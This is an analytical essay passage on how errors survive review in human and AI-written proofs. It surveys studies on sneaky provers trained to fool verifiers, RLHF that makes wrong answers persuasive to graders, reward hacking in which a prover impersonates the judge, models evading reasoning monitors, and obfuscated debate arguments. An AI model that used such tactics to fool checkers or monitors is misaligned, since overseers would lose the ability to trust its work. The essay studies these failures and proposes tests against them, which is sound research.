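The distinction between local and global errors also applies to AI-written proofs. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an error fatal if it invalidates the overall argument and recoverable if a minor correction or extra justification would fix it. The experts had to read each proof to the end, because models often make a recoverable error before a fatal one, and a checker who stops at the first error can miss the fatal one.

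The benchmark includes 245 proof problems from university courses and doctoral exams. It also tests whether models can recognise wrong proofs written by other models. The table shows where GPT-5.5 went wrong when writing proofs and when checking them.

| Type of error | In its own failed proofs | In wrong proofs it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal or misread problem | 41 | 11 |
| Unsupported premise or misapplied theorem | 12 | 1 |
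| Faulty reasoning, such as a logical leap or a false claim | 26 | 74 |
| Incomplete argument or wrong reference to an earlier step | 2 | 25 |
| Other | 13 | 1 |
| Total | 94 | 112 |

The largest group in the first column, misread questions, has no counterpart among the human errors described earlier, because Kempe and Voevodsky chose their own theorems. A model answering a set question can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement, and a referee who checks only the steps will approve it. This risk should be smaller when the model writes its own paper, because the paper states whatever it proves.

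Humans also make the errors in the other categories, which are leaving out conditions, misapplying true lemmas and relying on claims they have not proved. But the categories overlap. A false claim that a model presents as a "standard result" is also an unsupported premise, so Kong's team might count it in either the second row or the third. Their figures therefore do not contradict Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, who found unsupported premises everywhere.

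The second column gives Kong and colleagues' breakdown of the errors in the wrong proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted. A miss rate for each type of error would also require the number of proofs of that type in the test. For example, GPT-5.5 accepted only one proof with an unsupported premise or misapplied theorem, but if the test contained only two such proofs, it missed half of them. Overall, GPT-5.5 accepted about 27% of the wrong proofs. It also rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a serious error.

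How often a model fails also depends on the kind of proof. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 expert evaluators spent over 1,000 hours grading proofs of 272 university-level problems. Proofs with fundamental logical failures scored 0.25 out of 1, and those with lapses in exposition scored 0.9, which counted as a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every problem about ordinary differential equations, where proofs often follow a standard procedure, but on only 27% of those in combinatorics, where a proof may have to construct something new. First Proof's referees likewise saw the best results on problems that resembled published ones.

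Some AI graders also passed more of the proofs than the experts did. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90%, while the experts passed 68%. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that such graders sometimes reward persuasive language that lacks sound logic.

Human referees have some protection against this. Greiffenhagen's interviewees became suspicious when a proof suddenly turned vague, and the AI answers in First Proof often turned vague at the hardest step. But mathematicians also write "by standard arguments" in correct papers, usually for good reason. A referee who sees the phrase knows where to look, but can tell whether the argument exists only by knowing the field or working out the missing step.

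## Models trained to convince a checker

Rewarding a model whenever a checker accepts its argument could remove the telltale vagueness of the AI answers in First Proof without removing the errors. Researchers have studied this kind of training on school mathematics, reading comprehension and short programs.

### The helpful prover and the sneaky prover

In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover–verifier games, in which one model learns to argue for answers and a weaker one learns to judge the arguments. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI turned the idea into a training method for large language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

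"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" addresses a side effect of ordinary training, which can make a model's solutions less legible, meaning that a reader is less able to follow the reasoning and spot mistakes. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers to grade-school math problems helped it solve more of them, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

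The method uses problems with known answers. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier, a small model, receives correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover, a much larger model, receives problems and one of two roles, chosen at random. The helpful role rewards solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. The sneaky role rewards solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

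The team then adds the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and restarts both models from their original state. Each new verifier therefore learns from arguments that fooled the previous ones.

Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's batch of attempts at the same problem. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −V′ when it does not. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. The table applies this rule to four solutions with invented scores, which average 2.

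| Solution | Score | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 5 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Wrong but plausible | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct but muddled | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and muddled | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

A muddled solution loses a point in either role, even if it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritised fitting the role. The two roles then developed different styles, and the team suspects that the verifier learned to recognise the sneaky style instead of checking the mathematics.

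The game has two goals, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that both hold at equilibrium in an idealised game, where the prover can write anything and chooses its best reply to a fixed verifier. Real models do not meet these assumptions, so the team measured how hard each verifier was to fool.

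### What happened over the rounds

The sneaky prover needed more training with each round before its wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Kirchner's team also trained separate provers to attack the finished verifiers. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps if the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's power remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

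In a third version, the prover was not assigned a role and its reward was the verifier's score. After long enough training against a weak verifier, fewer than one in five of the prover's answers were correct. The verifier gave some wrong answers high scores, although nobody had rewarded answers for being wrong.

The sneaky prover's errors also changed. One early solution concerns a student who takes three exams in three hours. The first lasts 45 minutes and the second twice as long, so the third lasts 45 minutes. The solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. A solution from a later round divides 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It makes no other mistakes, but 3.25 rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so the final cost is wrong.

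The solution depends on that single slip, and a hurried reader could easily miss it. Not every late solution was so subtle, since another from the same round treats November as having 11 days. But when GPT-4 rated the solutions piece by piece, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed low, so the flaws had generally become more isolated.

In the main human study, 75 graders had 45 seconds per solution and made 15,983 judgements. They judged solutions from later rounds of the helpful prover faster and more accurately than those from earlier rounds. They did as well on solutions from the final round as on those from the model before this training. That earlier model wrote much as people do but solved fewer problems.

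These graders did not judge any sneaky solutions. Graders in an earlier pilot study did, and they became less accurate over the rounds. But there were only ten of them, and they worked through the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could also explain the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed", and it is their only direct evidence that a prover trained to fool a small model also gets better at fooling people. If the effect is real, the small model and the hurried graders miss some of the same errors.

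### Separating the answer from the explanation

Training for legibility reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner's helpful prover at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to find the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it is given the correct answer and must argue for a different one.

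| Model | Correct answers on the same test |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner's method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the combined system lost almost no accuracy. But the 22.3% figure probably makes the older method look worse than it is. Kim and Lee's version lost about three-fifths of the solver's accuracy, whereas the original lost about a quarter. They acknowledge that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of the loss.

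Kim and Lee observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they ran no human trials, so this does not show that people can check them more reliably. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator also rewrites those wrong solutions. Its training reward penalises convincing translations of wrong answers, but nobody has tested whether readers notice the errors that remain.

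### Training on human approval

The sneaky prover is rewarded for being wrong, but in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training can make wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly.

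In the first of the study's two tasks, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen's team trained it with two reward models, one based on judgements of such arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. In the second task, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward if a program passed its two easiest tests. This imitated the checking done by student graders, who averaged 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

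The team then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. For the reading task, 35 graders had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Graders' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
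|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the models hardly became more accurate. In the first, graders ended up doing worse than random guessing. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise.

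A lack of effort does not explain the rise in accepted errors either. Graders used the full three minutes on the reading task for outputs from both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct answers, accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs accepted rose much less. The effect therefore seems to come from the flawed rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

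The graders' comments suggest why they accepted more errors. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes supported one answer and then the other, or used evidence unrelated to its choice. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and used invented or selectively chosen evidence that graders found relevant. Its faulty claims about cause and effect also became harder to notice.

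The programs became harder to read, so graders relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the grader's first one. The program it wrote after training passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed all of the grader's tests, so the grader accepted it.

Training could have this effect because the reward and the graders had similar weaknesses. The programming reward correlated with the graders' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the graders' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). A second grader would therefore probably have missed many of the same errors.

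### A reward model without the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the reading experiments and found a serious problem. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could therefore score an argument only on how plausible it sounded, much as LaCour's reviewers had to judge his study without the survey firm's records.

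The model in training had little more information to work from. The code cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could not learn to answer those questions correctly, but it could still learn to give convincing answers.

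Chandna and colleagues re-ran the experiment with the general reward. Using roughly the original set-up, they again found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs does not fit that explanation. When they kept the newer model and prompts but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Changing the model or the prompts was therefore enough to prevent the original pattern, and they did not test which of the two mattered.

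Wen's team replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because human judges often have too little time or information to check everything. But their paper does not mention the restrictions. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They doubt only that the experiments show how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

Their criticism weakens the reading results more than the programming results. The code for the programming experiment also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has re-run that experiment. Chandna's team did not repeat the human study either, so their results don't show how often people would accept the corrected model's remaining wrong answers.

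The original study still shows that wrong answers can become more persuasive to people when the reward does not distinguish them from correct ones. This matters for research proofs because a checker often cannot confirm the hardest step.

### Provers told to defend wrong answers

Instructing a model to deceive is quicker than training it to, but the results may not apply to trained models. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity, and it did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF model. A similar detector had almost perfectly recognised flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger.

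In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions and instructed it to defend a wrong option. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that was not told about the instruction, could question it for up to 12 rounds before accepting or rejecting the answer.

Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of the 198 runs (6.1%). In a second test, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and asked to keep its defence convincing. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

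Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often than these deceptive answers. When Sonnet answered the same questions without being told to deceive, its first answer was wrong 47 times, and Haiku accepted seven of those answers unchanged (14.9%). Sonnet's honest mistakes were probably on the harder questions, where Haiku was also more likely to be wrong, while the deceptive runs included all the easy ones. The higher rate therefore does not mean that honest errors are more persuasive.

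On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 wrong first answers (32.1%) and 24 of its 96 correct ones (25.0%). A verifier can therefore do well on one set of questions and be useless on a harder one. *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (Shabadi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI judges missed more planted errors in research papers than in competition proofs, and that different models missed some of the same errors.

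Zhang and colleagues had no humans judge the answers. They also did not train Sonnet on Haiku's verdicts, so their rates do not measure how often a prover could fool Haiku after thousands of rewarded attempts.

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning. This evidence is similarly limited because it came largely from tests that instructed the models to evade the monitors, so it does not show how often they would do so on their own.

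### Errors that nobody sorted by kind

None of these studies tested whether training makes a prover more likely to produce the kinds of error that survived expert review in the historical cases. Kirchner's team measured how isolated the flaws were, and Wen's team described examples of misleading arguments, but neither counted missed cases, misapplied lemmas or unsupported premises before and after training. Zhang and colleagues recorded only whether the verifier accepted an answer.

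Some of these errors were also unlikely to occur in these tasks. A grade-school solution cites no earlier theorems, so it cannot misquote one as Roby did, and a problem about paint has no long list of cases in which to miss one. The graders had between 45 seconds and ten minutes, far less time than a mathematics referee spends on a paper. A referee might catch a division error that a hurried grader misses, so training against a more careful checker could favour different errors.

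## What the surviving errors have in common, and what they predict

Researchers need a list of error types before they can find out whether training changes which kinds of error a prover makes, and the cases so far provide one.

| Kind of error | Case | Why it looked sound | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case | Kempe's two swaps | His list of cases seemed complete, and the theorem is true | Heawood drew a map on which the method fails |
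| False or unsupported lemma | Voevodsky's lemma on presheaves | A trusted author had written a technical argument that resembled correct ones | Voevodsky lectured on the paper while Deligne checked every step |
| True lemma misapplied | OCB2's security proof | Each of its three steps was correct | Inoue and Minematsu found an attack |
| Notation hiding a condition | Cauchy's theorem on sums | The symbol *r*ₙ does not show that the remainder depends on *x* | Abel gave a counterexample, and Seidel found the faulty step |
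| Sound local steps that do not fit together | An AI answer to Abouzaid's question | The argument at each corner was correct | Abouzaid knew that the corners had to be compatible |
| Altered question or definition | An AI answer to Williams's question | The method was valid for an easier problem | Williams had excluded that method |
| Fabricated evidence | LaCour's survey | The design was good, and the results followed from the data | Broockman and Kalla tried a similar study and contacted the survey firm |

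The two AI answers never passed review, but referees have missed human errors of both kinds. Kempe's proof also belongs in the fifth row. The referee of theHigherGeometer's paper apparently overlooked a misdescribed definition.

Readers can find most of these errors only by comparing two things that each look right alone, such as a lemma's conditions and the author's use of it, or a dataset and someone else's survey. Voevodsky's lemma is an exception, since a careful reader could have found the mistake by reading only its proof.

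Readers can keep trusting an author after someone points out a gap in a proof. Axiom Math's software found that Robert Aumann's proof of a 1976 theorem, which economists still teach, relies on an assumption that he stated but never proved. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times, asked his colleagues about it. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), they told him that the assumption made sense and that Aumann knew it.

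People found all the human errors in the table by building an example, attacking a cipher, preparing lectures or trying to repeat a study, rather than through another ordinary review. This kind of correction takes time, and it depends on people being able to use a flawed result without too much harm. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where the harm may be too great. If AI agents write the research that developers use to decide whether the next model is safe, the developers might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous model.

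### Errors made and errors missed

The number of surviving errors of a given kind is the number authors make multiplied by the share reviewers miss. The figures below are invented.

| Kind of error | Made per 1,000 papers | Miss rate | Survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| False or unsupported lemma | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Altered definition | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Reviewers are worse at catching altered definitions than any other type of error in the table. Altered definitions are the smallest group among the errors that survive review, at about 3% of the total, only because honest authors seldom alter definitions.

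Someone who only wants an argument accepted need not make errors in the same proportions as honest authors. If 1,000 flawed arguments each contained one error, in the proportions above, about 365 would pass. If every error were an altered definition, 900 would pass. Bowkis and colleagues similarly expect training on human approval to concentrate an AI agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

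Training can lead a model to favor errors that the checker misses, even if the model doesn't plan to. If developers keep only the flawed arguments that the checker accepted, and train the next version of the model to make errors in the same proportions, each round multiplies the relative frequency of each kind of error by its miss rate.

| Rounds of training | Missed cases | Bad lemmas | Altered definitions |
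|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 28% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| 5 | 9% | 47% | 44% |
| 10 | under 1% | 5% | 95% |

Real training is more complicated than this simple model. A prover cannot support every false claim by altering a definition, and in the model, an error that the prover never makes cannot become more common.

The miss rates may also change. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, warns that people who audit a stream of nearly flawless work will struggle to stay alert for rare failures. Reviewers may therefore miss altered definitions partly because they see so few. If these errors became common, reviewers would probably start comparing definitions. If that reduced the miss rate for altered definitions to 0.4, bad lemmas would become the prover's best option. Errors should therefore concentrate most strongly when the checker stays the same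 throughout training.

### What models find when the checker does not change

Lean is an extreme example of a fixed checker. Its miss rate for logical errors should be zero, so a prover that only has to satisfy Lean can get a wrong answer accepted only by proving a different statement from the one intended. This has happened at least once. The mathematical physicist John Baez reports that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of a problem posed by Paul Erdős by exploiting a mistake in the problem's formalization.

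Language models are less predictable checkers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model, the prover, on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. The judge stayed fixed throughout training, did not see the correct answers, and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The prover's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that were in its favour.

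The prover's accuracy on new problems rose to about 73% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. Its solutions increasingly relied on authoritative language and mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes included claims that the problem was flawed. The judge accepted unjustified claims, and its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Some of these tricks resemble the historical errors. An unjustified claim in an authoritative tone is an unsupported premise, much like the "fundamental result" in the AI answer to Hairer's question. Declaring a problem flawed replaces the question with an easier one. But the most common trick, inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, has no historical counterpart and would be unlikely to persuade a human referee. By 60% of the way through training, the prover did this in almost every solution.

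Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make other "alien mistakes" that reviewers do not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. The seven kinds above are therefore not a complete list of what a trained prover might do.

Training a model to get its answers accepted can also make it more accurate. When Kenton's team instructed the prover to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy rose to roughly the usual peak. The team's explanation is that solving the problem was an easier way to win. If so, persuasive errors should appear mainly on problems the model cannot solve, which are often the ones where a checker most needs help.

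Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a single model trained on an AI judge's verdicts learned to fool the judge in every set-up they tried. They suspect that a model trained strongly enough will find flaws in any fixed source of reward. Their experiments support this for AI judges and mathematics problems, but they did not test human experts.

AI and human checkers may share weaknesses. AI judges learn largely from human writing, and the one in Kenton's experiments favoured long critiques. In the study by Wen's team, the programming reward and the human graders also had similar weaknesses. But a prover that learns to impersonate a judge is probably using a tactic that works only on machines.

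### The protection of a true conclusion

Many of the flawed proofs in the earlier sections were of true theorems, including the four-colour theorem, Roby's theorem and the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Similarly, of the 28 reviews in Lamport's count that reported an error, 17 (61%) did not report a false result.

When a theorem is true, people can safely rely on it even if its proof is flawed, as they did with Roby's theorem. Such a proof is also often easy to repair. A reader commenting on the mathematician David Bessis's newsletter suggested that this is because true statements usually have many possible proofs. The reader added that anyone who used the false part of a theorem would soon run into a contradiction. If so, the surviving errors would tend to be in cases that nobody has needed yet. This argument is plausible but informal, and nobody has measured whether it holds.

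Sometimes nobody knows whether the conclusion is true. In one case Bernstein lists, Daniel Biss and Benson Farb retracted a theorem in 2009, four years after *Inventiones Mathematicae* published it, and wrote that it "should be considered an open problem".

If the share in Lamport's count holds, about 61 of every 100 flawed proofs that honest authors get through review still lead readers to a true result. If a sneaky prover like the one in Kirchner's experiments wrote the proofs, none of them would, because its reward depends on the answer being wrong. A prover rewarded only for acceptance would fall somewhere in between, depending on how often it finds the right answer. The historical record therefore makes surviving errors look less harmful than they would be in arguments from either prover.

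False claims are also harder for a prover to defend, because people can test them. Nobody could argue for long that three colours are enough for every map, because a map with one country surrounded by three others that all touch each other needs four.

A deceiver would therefore prefer false claims that are hard to test. OCB2's security theorem was false, but it lasted fourteen years because refuting it required inventing an attack. It would be even harder to test the claim that a model will behave well in situations too dangerous to create on purpose. Referees check surprising results more closely, which is a sensible use of limited time when authors are honest, but it gives a dishonest prover a reason to defend false claims that sound familiar.

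### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the examples so far, a reviewer who finds the flaw can reject the argument. In some arguments, everyone involved can know there is a flaw without being able to find it. Such arguments cause trouble for AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. In this method, two AI models argue for opposing answers and break their disagreement into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one a person can judge.

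*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which is long and contains very few false steps. Neither debater knows where those steps are, so the honest one can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere.

Their simplest example is about prime factors. Mathematicians can often show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If *p* is an odd prime, 2 to the power *p* − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*. But 2⁹⁰ leaves remainder 64 when divided by 91, so 91 is not prime. This calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13.

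RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any prime factors chooses a suitable number *X* and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor of *X* or above.

At least one of these is false, but the honest debater would have to learn something about the factors to know which. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater can divide each range again. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is hard.

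Logic provides a more general method. To defend a false claim *F*, choose a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then assert both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. Each can be split again in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of them false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has less than a 5% chance of finding it.

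Barnes and Christiano used physics questions in their trials, and they believe a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. Honest arguments did not look very different. Two of them, each less than half written out, already had about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If 30 claims each have an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 74%.

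The dispute over Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem was similar, although nobody designed it that way, because Simpson did not say where their proof went wrong. But he had a counterexample, and a checker who suspects an obfuscated argument may not have one.

### Prover–estimator debate

In the original form of debate, the opponent must choose which claim to challenge, and so has to guess where the flaw is. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have the opponent estimate probabilities instead. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice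 earns points if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors.

Suppose Alice's conclusion needs ten smaller claims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither of them knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. That gives the conclusion no chance of being true, but gives each smaller claim a 90% chance. If Alice picks one and says that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she earns

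0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that it is too high also earns zero on average. Bob has defeated an obfuscated argument without locating the flaw.

But Bob can give the same answer when all ten claims are true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 too low on each smaller claim, so an honest Alice has little to gain by exposing him. To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that her argument is stable. They call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being changed to the wrong answer.

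An argument whose ten steps must all hold has a ρ of 10. Changing one step at random always destroys the conclusion, though each step has only a 0.1 probability of being chosen. With 100 steps, ρ is 100. Conclusions based on accumulated evidence are more stable. If eight of twelve studies support a drug, changing two of those eight removes the majority. When the two are chosen at random, each supporting study has a one-in-four chance of being changed, so ρ is 4. It stays at 4 for larger collections if two-thirds of the studies are in favour.

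The protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims at each step. It therefore works best for arguments with several independent lines of support and worst for ordinary mathematical proofs, which fail if any necessary step fails. The protocol tends to reject Alice's argument if it is unstable, even when it is correct. It still works against false arguments, because Bob can defeat an unstable one without much more computing power than Alice used to make it.

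The guarantees also require that an honest Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly and that the person at the end judges the last one correctly. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving acknowledged that systematic human bias can break the method. If people share a blind spot about the final claim, the debate will not remove it. He also wrote that the two models need similar abilities, because a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot answer.

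In the same discussion, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge who rejects every argument that might be obfuscated will also reject honest ones, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument can be built from enough independent evidence, but the judge must know that the evidence is independent. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be easy when the same AI model has written ten papers that may all share an assumption.

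An early preprint of the theory itself defined stability using the probability of each claim given the others, and this error in the definition made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later became co-authors, found the mistake and corrected it by using each claim's overall probability.

The first attempt to train models with the full protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used questions about long passages and found that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. They conclude that ordinary training may not reach the honest strategies that the theory predicts. But they used a model with only about one billion parameters and updated the prover at most 20 times. They also trained the estimator to match the answers of an AI judge, not to win the game. The experiment shows that this set-up did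 not work, but it provides little evidence about larger models.

A simpler form of debate has done better. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the prover's solution. The prover's accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the prover's reward was based on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy did not fall as training continued.

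But the critic also learned to mislead the judge. When the judge was weaker, the critic routinely invented quotations from the prover's solution. The team also had to limit the length of critiques, because without a limit the critic won almost every debate.

### Predictions that experiments could test

If the number of surviving errors of each kind is the number made times the fraction missed, then training a prover against a checker should cause the fastest growth in the kinds the checker misses most often, even if they were rare at the start. Researchers could test this with existing methods. They would plant errors of each kind to measure the checker's miss rates, train the prover against that checker, and sort the errors the checker accepts before and after training. If the prover's most common errors are still the most common after long training, the argument is wrong or leaves out something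 important, such as how hard each kind of error is to produce.

The errors a prover makes should depend on the checker it is trained against. A prover should alter the question much more often if its checker is given only the prover's restatement than if its checker is given the original. Retraining the checker on the arguments that fooled it should spread the errors over more kinds, since whichever kind the prover used most would keep becoming less effective.

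Human experts could then judge the same arguments. If people and AI models tend to miss the same errors, arguments that fooled the AI checker should also fool experts more often than wrong answers from before training do. If the prover has mainly learned tricks like impersonating the judge, experts should do no worse on its arguments than on those earlier answers. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would have to report results for each kind of error, because an average could hide a large increase in one.

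Researchers could also test the effect of a true conclusion by putting the same faulty step into proofs of true and false theorems and giving them to different referees. If a few examples are enough to refute the false theorem, referees should catch the error more often in its proof than in the true theorem's. If the false theorem is hard to test, referees should miss the error about equally often in both proofs, and a deceptive prover would lose little by arguing for something false.

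Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise in which one team tells an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, looks for them. This would produce a catalogue of errors that escape review. The exercise would be most useful if it included both instructed and trained models and compared the kinds of error each produces.

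## Checks aimed at each kind of error

Most of these errors are visible only when the reader compares two things, so a check for one of them requires the reader to write down both.

| Kind of error | Check |
|---|---|
| Missed case | List the cases and what each step relies on, then look for small examples that break a step |
| False or unsupported lemma | Label every load-bearing claim as proved, cited or assumed |
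| True lemma misapplied | List the conditions of the cited theorem and find where the proof establishes each one |
| Notation hiding a condition | Write out every "for every" and "there is" in order, and give each new quantity its own name |
| Sound local steps that do not fit together | State what the steps have to agree on, and prove it separately |
| Altered question or definition | Compare the final statement with the original question |
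| Fabricated evidence | Ask for the raw data and compare them with an independent source |

### What each check involves

Kempe's list of cases was complete, so listing them would not have saved his proof. He also needed to write down what each swap relies on, which might have revealed that the first swap can undo a condition the second needs. A search for small examples would have helped only if it tested his method instead of the theorem and went as far as graphs with nine vertices. The lowest average failure rate that Gethner's groups measured on the Fritsch graph was 3.6%. At that rate, a program that tried 100 random numberings would have about a 97% chance of finding the flaw.

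Labelling claims as proved, cited or assumed exposes unsupported premises if whoever writes the labels recognises them. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, had Claude Opus 4.8 follow a similar rule while designing payments to discourage people from manipulating course grades. The model correctly declined to claim that the payments would balance. In a separate attempt, a second model told to refute the results caught three false claims, including one about balanced payments. Koren tried this on a single problem and has not verified the rest of the mathematics, so it shows only that such catches can happen. Searching for phrases like "well-known" takes less work, but it flagged only four of the eight AI-written proofs in the audit.

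When a proof cites a theorem, the checker looks for the line that establishes each of the theorem's conditions. In OCB2's security proof, no line showed that the same mask never appears in both versions of XEX\*. The list of conditions can also be incomplete. Nie and colleagues found that a lemma in a book they used holds only if a certain group has an odd number of elements, a condition the book does not mention. The condition holds where the book uses the lemma, but an author who applied the lemma elsewhere could go wrong.

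Cauchy's error becomes visible when we write the number of terms as *n*(α), to show that it depends on α. We can then see that the proof requires choosing α both before and after *n*(α).

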